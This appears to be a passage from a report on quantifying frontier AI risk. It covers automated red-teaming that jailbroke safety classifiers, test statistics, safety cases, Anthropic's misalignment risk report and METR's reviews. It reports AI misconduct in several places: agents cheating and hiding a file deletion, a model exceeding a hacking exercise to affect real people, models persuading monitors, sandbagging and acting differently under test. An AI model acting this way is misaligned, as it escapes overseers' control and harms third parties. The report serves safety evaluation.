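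The comparison paired eight challenges about biological weapons with three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the automated system beat the best human result in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had been open for weeks or months.

In November, Anthropic gave more details of the system, which it calls Anvil and which runs on its Claude models. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that participants in one of the bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight challenges, plus weaker ones for three others. A developer that relied on this bounty alone would have thought its classifiers were much stronger than they were.

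Anvil did equally well in cybersecurity. Outside experts attempted 22 combinations of hacking task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic didn't count nine of those because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, each time finding its first way past the safeguards within three and a half hours.

The safeguards did increase the number of messages an attack needed. Most hacking tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without them and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. Clymer and colleagues' method needs this kind of measurement, but they assume that the extra effort takes up a novice's time. A person would need weeks to send 10,000 messages, while an automated attacker can send them in an afternoon. Attackers could not easily use Claude itself for this, because when Anthropic turned on the attacking model's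 safeguards, they blocked 97% of the sessions. An attacker would need another capable model with weaker safeguards.

None of these results is an estimate of risk, because they don't show how many people will try to misuse the model, how much closer a jailbreak would bring them to a weapon, or how soon the company would ban them. Anvil may also have an advantage over real attackers, since it has tools for probing the scores that the classifiers give its requests.

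Nor did Anvil find everything. Researchers sorted samples of its attacks and the human ones into 54 strategies, of which both sides had found 30, humans alone 18 and Anvil alone 6. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animal twice, and the same arithmetic gives a rough total here. Humans found 48 strategies and Anvil 36, with 30 in common, so the estimate is

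48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58

or about four strategies that neither side found. This assumes that the two searches were independent. If both tended to find the most obvious strategies, as seems likely, they missed more than four.

### How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Red-teaming looks for the worst case. A developer may also want to know how often a model fails in ordinary use, for example by deleting important files while carrying out a harmless task. If it fails with probability p in each test, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, set this equal to 5%:

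(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests without a failure. For a rate below 1 in a million, it needs three million such tests. A single failure among the three million raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in a million, and the developer would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back down to 1 in a million.

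The developer also has to detect the failures. If the grading software catches only half of them, the developer needs six million tests with no recorded failure.

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that testing to this level would take more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also considered two shortcuts. One was to predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it fell as programmers repaired faults, but these predictions were not accurate enough at very low rates. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one could correct another. This helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same input, and proving that they almost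 never do takes as much testing as before.

The worry about shared failures came from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone who knows almost nothing else about a system should expect after it has run for a time t without failing. Under a standard assumption that expresses this ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

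t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A model that has passed three million tests without a failure would have only an even chance of passing the next three million. For a 99% chance, it would need to have passed about 300 million. Other evidence, such as a careful design process or experience with similar systems, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up for a shortfall of several powers of ten.

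AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three million short tests may therefore be affordable, but three million tasks that each take a model several hours would not be. The result also holds only if the tests resemble what people will do with the model.

### Attackers, changing use and shared weaknesses

The rule of three treats each test as a random draw from future use, but attackers search for the rare requests that work and then reuse them.

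Replaying old attacks can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against attacks that adapt to it. Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks against successive versions of another kind of classifier, which stops users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, an almost 80-fold drop. Anthropic also tested the classifiers with Anvil, which adapts its attacks to each version. 智东西 reports that Anvil needed only about three times as many requests to succeed against the new classifiers as against the old ones. Developers repair the weaknesses that old attacks exploited, so replaying those attacks mainly confirms that the repairs worked.

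In real use, the improvement differed widely between models. The success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic improved other protections during the same period, so the drop can't all be attributed to the classifiers.

Ordinary use changes as well. Suppose a model's true failure rate is well below 1 in a million on today's requests, and then a new product introduces a kind of task on which the model fails once in 1,000 times. If this task makes up just 1% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to at least 10 in a million. The developer's three million tests were accurate at the time, but they no longer reflect how people use the model.

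Safeguards can also share weaknesses, like the two hydraulic systems in the earlier aircraft example. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier, especially if the same company trained both on similar examples. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1 dangerous request in 100, and the classifier usually misses 1 in 100 but misses half of the ones the model answers. Then 1 request in 200 gets through both, 50 times as many as if the failures were independent. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards together.

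### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to predict how often very small language models would produce a specific word or word fragment. They ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to find the true rates, and selected outputs that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. They then tested methods for estimating these rates, allowing each method only about 65,000 runs, too few to observe most of the outputs even once.

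The most accurate methods used importance sampling, in which the tester draws more of the inputs that seem likely to produce the output, then corrects for the oversampling. If the tester draws these inputs 10,000 times as often as they normally occur, and 1% of the draws produce the output, the true rate is about 1 in a million.

Importance sampling misses any failure that its search cannot find. Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from the models' internal activity on ordinary inputs, which could in principle reveal a risk that nobody knows how to trigger. These estimates were less accurate than those from importance sampling, but still better than simple sampling. Both methods require a precise description of how likely each input is, which researchers can write for an experiment but nobody has for the requests of future terrorists.

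Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can answer the same question safely many times and then give a dangerous answer. For each test question, they estimated the probability of a dangerous answer, even if it was tiny. They then used the riskiest questions in a small sample to forecast how risky the worst question would be in a much larger sample. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

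The forecast relies on a regular pattern in how the highest risk grows with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is this chance, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.05 for the riskiest of 100,000 questions, which means a 13% chance of a dangerous answer.

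Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A developer could use this to learn before release that a problem absent from a small trial would probably appear among millions of users. But the forecast assumes that later questions are like the earlier ones, which stops being true if an attacker discovers a new type of jailbreak.

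A later paper, *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), forecasts how often a model will give a particular result at least once in a large number of tries. The method estimates how much the chance of success varies between requests, because the average alone can be misleading. If every dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, about 63% of them will get through at least once in 100 tries. If 1% of requests always get through and the others never do, the average for a single try is the same, but only 1% will get through in 100 tries.

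### How the measured failure rates compare

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. The tracker gives the chance that an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards. These attempts use attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's public competitions. The tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

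| Model | Chemical weapons, per attempt | Biological weapons, per attempt | Cheating, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

To see what break rate a limit might require, suppose again that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that breaking the safeguards once would raise a person's chance of success by one percentage point. The safeguards can then fail for at most 1 person in 2,000 (20 × 1% × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000). If each person makes 100 independent attempts to break them, the break rate must be no more than about 5 in a million per attempt. Showing this would take 600,000 tests without a break. Astra's measured rate of 2.9% is 5,800 times higher, and at that rate about 95% of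 the attackers would break the safeguards at least once.

The real gap is probably smaller. One forbidden answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and attackers may need dozens. Gray Swan also tests with attacks that skilled people have already refined, while many real attackers would start with weaker ones. If account bans limited each person to three attempts, the permitted rate would rise to about 1 in 6,000, but Astra's measured rate would still be about 170 times too high. To meet this limit, a developer would have to rely heavily on the other safeguards, or show that attackers are fewer or less capable than the example assumes.

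Skill varies greatly between attackers. In Gray Swan's competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each. The overall rate is therefore too high for most participants and too low for the best. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by recording a separate curve for each member of the red team.

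The cheating rates measure failures that happen without an attacker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, so every model completes at least 125 runs.

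A model that never cheated in 125 runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 2.4%. Runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, and if the five runs of each scenario added no information beyond the first, the test would amount to 25 independent trials, with an upper bound of about 11%. Most cheating does little harm, so a developer can stay below a limit on catastrophes without eliminating it. But the developer needs to know how often an agent's shortcut would destroy something irreplaceable or disable a safety system, and a test with 25 scenarios is far too small to measure that.

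## Building and reviewing the overall safety argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have a risk model, hundreds of test results and several red-team reports, but none of these shows by itself that the risk is below a limit. A safety case, which British nuclear operators already have to produce, combines them into a single argument. In a safety case for a frontier model, the developer has to show that the model is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

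### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim. If the developer wants to show that it meets a risk threshold, the top claim should state the threshold. In the blackout example, the claim would be that the model adds at most 0.001 catastrophes a year. If the claim were only that the model is "acceptably safe", each reviewer would have to decide what limit to apply.

The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each with evidence. It also states its assumptions, for example that one blackout in ten is catastrophic. Then someone looks for reasons each step might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. The table shows this for the model that solved 30% of the hacking tasks, against a capability threshold of 49%.

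| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds no significant risk except through attacks on power companies | A survey of possible attacks | It may also help people attack water systems |
| At most 12 groups a year will attack | Records of past attacks | The model may tempt new groups to try |
| A score below 49% keeps an attack's chance of success below 0.17% | Experts' estimates | Real attacks may be easier than the test tasks |
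| The model's true score is below 49% | Its score of 30% | Attackers may try each task many times |
| The score will stay below 49% until the next test | The effect of past updates | Someone may connect the model to better tools |

The developer has to answer each defeater with more evidence, such as a retest that allows more attempts, or with a narrower claim. If it can't, it should record the doubt for whoever makes the final decision.

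Reviewers also need to check whether the sub-claims together are enough to show that the risk is below the limit. Without the sub-claim about the number of attacks, the other four could all be true while the risk was above the limit.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

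### What critics found in older industries

Safety cases developed largely in British industry, including nuclear power and chemicals. They spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, so they would have to analyse their own hazards as well as follow rules.

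A safety case can also hide a hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The safety case for the Nimrod fleet, finished the year before, had missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise to confirm that belief.

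Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the method itself encourages this kind of confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away the rest. She wants analysts to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

The criticism applies particularly to AI companies, because the company that writes the argument usually wants to release the model. Looking for defeaters can help, especially if the person looking has nothing to gain from the release.

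### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The most detailed argument of this kind from a frontier developer concerns misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic made a first attempt in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to the forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model.

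Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a longer version, which mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The argument has eight claims.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Whether the models have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | "very unlikely" |
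| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | "low" |
| 5 | Whether safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | "likely" |
| 6 | Whether they would do so for the pervasive misalignment in claim 3 | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | Whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to happen | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately | "low" |

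Anthropic's evidence for claim 1 includes a benchmark of covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to do harm without anyone noticing. If a model lacks these skills, any harmful aims it has are less dangerous because staff would probably catch it in time.

Known misalignment, the subject of claim 2, includes any harmful tendencies Anthropic has already found. More examples emerged around the time of the report from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The risk report did not draw on these transcripts. It assessed the situation as of 15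 July, and the institute published its findings on 4 August. If a model misbehaves often, expected harm can be low only if the consequences are small or someone stops it early.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with training processes that researchers had designed to cause trouble. It also rates such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on a review of how it trained these models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment, a set of investigations into how the models behave.

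Mowshowitz lists several training problems that Anthropic disclosed elsewhere in the report, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic had also repeatedly let grading affect the models' written reasoning. A model that gets better grades for some kinds of reasoning may learn to write what the graders like, which makes its reasoning weaker evidence of what it is trying to do.

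Claim 4 concerns misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which Anthropic's tests may not have included. Anthropic argues that severe cases of this kind are also unlikely.

Claims 5 and 6 rely on safeguards. Anthropic reviews what its models have done inside the company and blocks some actions in advance. It assesses harms that staff could reverse separately from those they couldn't. It also separately considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic is less confident that safeguards would contain pervasive misalignment, presumably because a model with harmful aims in every setting would have more chances to get around the safeguards.

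The other claims cover the whole risk only if Claim 7 is true. Claim 8 covers a model that somebody has secretly trained to cause harm.

Anthropic lists four limitations:

- The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.
- Capabilities and harmful tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Misalignment that depends on context may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

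These are defeaters that Anthropic has recorded but not ruled out. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review is a weak check on the central question because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty.

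### Whether "low" means a number

The eight claims and the overall conclusion are all stated in words, without numbers. Anthropic's policy doesn't give a number for this risk either. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe. It doesn't specify how large an increase is substantial, or how sure the developer must be.

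Other fields have published scales that assign probabilities to such words, but the scales differ. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 10% or less, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%.

The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* rewrites Anthropic's argument as a product of probabilities, each with a verbal level. Putting invented numbers on the words shows how much they leave open. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "unlikely" to mean 10%, and thinks safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work will fail 40% of the time. The chance that a model has pervasive misalignment, has strong covert capabilities and gets past the safeguards is then

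0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 in 10,000

A second reader who takes the first two words to mean 10% and 30% gets

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2%

which is 30 times higher. Both might call the result low, but only the first would find that the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. As in the earlier example of loss of control, the true figure would be higher if the conditions tend to occur together.

Anthropic could reasonably object that a single number would look more precise than the evidence behind it. A range would avoid this, and readers could still see whether the company meant 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

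Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks vague claims are a more basic problem than the missing numbers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort auditing the claims in a safety case and more producing evidence. They should publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how well the investigators did their job.

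This is a good reason to publish more evidence, but it doesn't remove the need for an argument. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is enough to release a model, and a structured argument shows how they reached that decision from the evidence.

### METR's review

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

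The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reliably detect a high risk.

The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) summarizes their reasons, which concern several of the eight claims. The benchmark of covert capabilities was a poor substitute for testing whether a model could evade Anthropic's own monitoring. It missed some forms of deception that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Some incidents also fitted the description of severe, context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic had argued that such cases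 were unlikely, so the reviewers doubted its whole argument on that point.

The internal version of the report also contained past examples of worrying behaviour and described how the monitoring had responded. Because of these examples, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. They also rated the risk higher for two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research. A reader of the public version could not have reached the same view, and the reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the things it had withheld.

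That leaves limited capability as the main reason to think the risk was low. The criticism of the benchmark also weakens some of the evidence for limited capability, so the reviewers' agreement has to depend on a broader judgement of what the models could do.

An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve, whereas safeguards that kept the risk low might still do so for a somewhat stronger model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had earlier relied on limited capability for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were much weaker models. It also suggested that Anthropic might be overconfident in some of its conclusions.

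The reviewers' main recommendations were to test the whole monitoring system by trying to defeat it, and to add a missing path to harm, in which AI systems undermine the company's own decisions about safety. The second recommendation matters for claim 7, because a list of dangers that omits a serious one isn't sufficient. It also matters for the safety case itself, because a misaligned system that helps to collect and analyse the evidence could influence the argument that it is safe.

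METR also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated research, and again judged the conclusion separately from the argument. In February, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from this source was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. For the August report, METR had access to much more of Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

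A weak argument for a true conclusion is still a problem, because the company may reuse the argument for its next model, and the conclusion may not be true of that model.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case for a release comes too late to prevent harm during training. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI therefore proposes that companies write structured safety documents before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

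The documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it from other systems, and watches for misbehaviour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. When the argument is complete, another member of the team looks for flaws in it, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The people responsible for the training run must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and each can veto the run.

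The safety argument can also become invalid during a training run. Under OpenAI's practices, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once. The company also wants auditors to have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. It was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

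The dissent report addresses confirmation bias directly by making someone responsible for finding flaws. But that person works for the same company, often with the same information, and may hesitate to delay a colleague's project. OpenAI could measure how well the process works by planting errors in practice safety cases and counting how many the dissenters find. If they miss half, a report that lists no flaws is weak evidence that a safety case is sound.

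Nor does a veto supply the numerical limit on risk that OpenAI's framework for releases also lacks.

### Combining confidence across claims

Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims in the blackout example. If errors in them are independent, its confidence that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it would need to be about 99% confident in each claim.

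The remaining 23% can contribute most of the risk. Suppose the model adds 0.0005 catastrophes a year if all five sub-claims are true, which is half the limit, but 0.01 if any of them is false. The expected number is then

0.77 × 0.0005 + 0.23 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0027

or more than two and a half times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Further work to reduce the 0.0005 would hardly help, while checking the weakest sub-claim could help a great deal.

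If a single mistake would make all five sub-claims false, and nothing else could, the developer can be 95% confident in the whole argument, rather than 77%. If the sub-claims never fail together, their 5% chances of failure add up to 25%, and confidence falls to 75%. So when an argument needs every claim to be true, shared errors tend to raise confidence in the whole.

They have the opposite effect when several arguments support the same claim, because each argument is a backup for the others, like the second hydraulic system in the aircraft example.

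Anthropic's claim 3 has this structure. None of its four supporting arguments goes further than "unlikely", yet together they are meant to show that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each argument rated "unlikely" multiplies the odds against misalignment by four, and each rated "somewhat unlikely" multiplies them by two. Starting from even odds, four independent arguments give

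4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 to 1 against

which is a probability of about 1.5%.

But suppose Anthropic's models behave well whenever they recognise a test. This could mislead the company about both its earlier and current models, so the two strongest arguments would lose their force. The other two give odds of only 4 to 1 against, or a probability of 20%. In its list of limitations, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer should ask how many of the four arguments would still hold if that were true.

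All these calculations start from a confidence level that somebody has to choose. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that they gave trustworthy results. Researchers usually demonstrated a method on one example where the answer looked plausible, but Graydon and Holloway could construct other cases where it was not. They advised against relying on such calculations to approve a critical system until someone had validated the methods.

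In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to assign confidence to a safety case for the claim that a model was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify numbers for the individual claims, but in trying they found weaknesses that they could then repair. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who gave estimates, saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers. Such a panel can be consistent and still be wrong, particularly if its members are copies of one model. They also proposed a way to rank defeaters (possible reasons the argument fails), so that a developer with little time can investigate the most important ones first.

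## Allowing for error when deciding whether to proceed

A safety case's final risk estimate could be wrong, so an estimate below the limit doesn't prove that the risk is below it. Before seeing the estimate, a developer or regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept and who must resolve it.

### Which figure to compare with the limit

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model may add at most 0.001 catastrophes a year. The developer runs its risk model thousands of times with different plausible inputs. Half of the results are below 0.0002 and 95% are below 0.003. They follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, with many low results and a few very high ones. Its mean is

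median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(0.003 ÷ 0.0002) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.65

or about 0.0008, four times the median. Whether the model passes depends on the rule.

| Rule | Figure to compare with 0.001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed if the median is below the limit | 0.0002 | Proceed |
| Proceed if the mean is below the limit | 0.0008 | Proceed |
| Proceed if the 95th percentile is below the limit | 0.003 | Stop |
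| Stop only if the 5th percentile is above the limit | 0.000013 | Proceed |

Under the median rule, the developer only has to show that the risk is more likely than not to be below the limit. The rule ignores how far above the limit the risk could be. In this example, the risk has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the limit, and those cases account for about three-quarters of the expected catastrophes.

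The mean weights each possible value of the risk by its probability, so it suits a limit meant to cap the expected number of catastrophes. American nuclear regulators chose mean estimates for their 1986 safety goals. The mean also rises with uncertainty. If the developer knew less, and the median stayed the same but the 95th percentile were 0.006, the mean would be about 0.0017 and the model would fail.

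The 95th-percentile rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit. To pass, the developer could cut the whole range to a third of its present level. It could also collect better evidence until the 95th percentile was no more than five times the median, which might let the model pass unchanged.

The last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the model. With the same spread, it would allow a median risk of up to 0.015, which is 225 times the median of about 0.00007 that the 95th-percentile rule would allow. A limit that looks strict can therefore be very loose if the regulator has to prove that a model exceeds it.

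However, a percentile rule ignores how high the risk might be beyond the chosen percentile. If there were a 4% chance that a model's yearly risk was 1 in 10 and a 96% chance that it was zero, the model would pass at the 95th percentile, although its mean risk would be four times the limit. A regulator could avoid this by requiring both the mean and the 95th percentile to be below the limit.

### The safety margin in the EU code

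Most developers can't produce a credible probability distribution, but they can still leave a margin below the limit. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Signatories should also consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

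Several modest errors can together use up a large margin. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the risk is 0.0002, a fifth of the limit. Better tools then raise the risk by half, the developer missed another increase of half because its elicitation was weak, and the safeguards stop 80% of attacks instead of 90%, which doubles the number that get through. These errors multiply the risk by 4.5 (1.5 × 1.5 × 2), to 0.0009. If the safeguards stopped only 70%, the risk would be 0.00135, above the limit.

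Anthropic had to raise an earlier risk rating after discovering that some of its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Any margin for error in the original rating would have had to cover a gap in safeguards that nobody at the company knew about.

#### Margins in capability, time and computation

In the blackout example, where the capability threshold is a score of 49%, the developer could add safeguards at 40%. This margin is easy to check, but models might gain nine points in a year or in a month. The developer can instead define the margin as a period of time, and test often enough that a new model is unlikely to cross the threshold between tests.

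Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an earlier example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, it takes less than four months, so an assessment every six months would come too late.

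The pace is uncertain too. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If effective compute sped up in the same proportion, the fourfold margin would last about 2.7 to 5 months. A cautious developer has to plan for the shorter period.

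### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stronger protections without waiting to find out. These included overlapping safeguards such as the classifiers described earlier, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but activated the safeguards as a precaution.

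Both companies acted as the 95th-percentile rule would require, and a simple comparison of costs supports them. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm if the model has reached the threshold, but none if it hasn't. They are worth adding if the chance that it has is above

$50 million ÷ $2 billion = 2.5%

If the only adequate response were a delay that cost $1 billion, the same calculation would justify the delay only at a probability above 50%. Companies will therefore probably add a filter early but want much more evidence before they pause.

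In August 2026, OpenAI delayed training because it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. In the same month, by contrast, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

In November, Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research, specifically the condition that AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph.

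On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had reached the threshold. It had relied on its forecasts for later models and the general pace of its work, not on measurements of its existing models.

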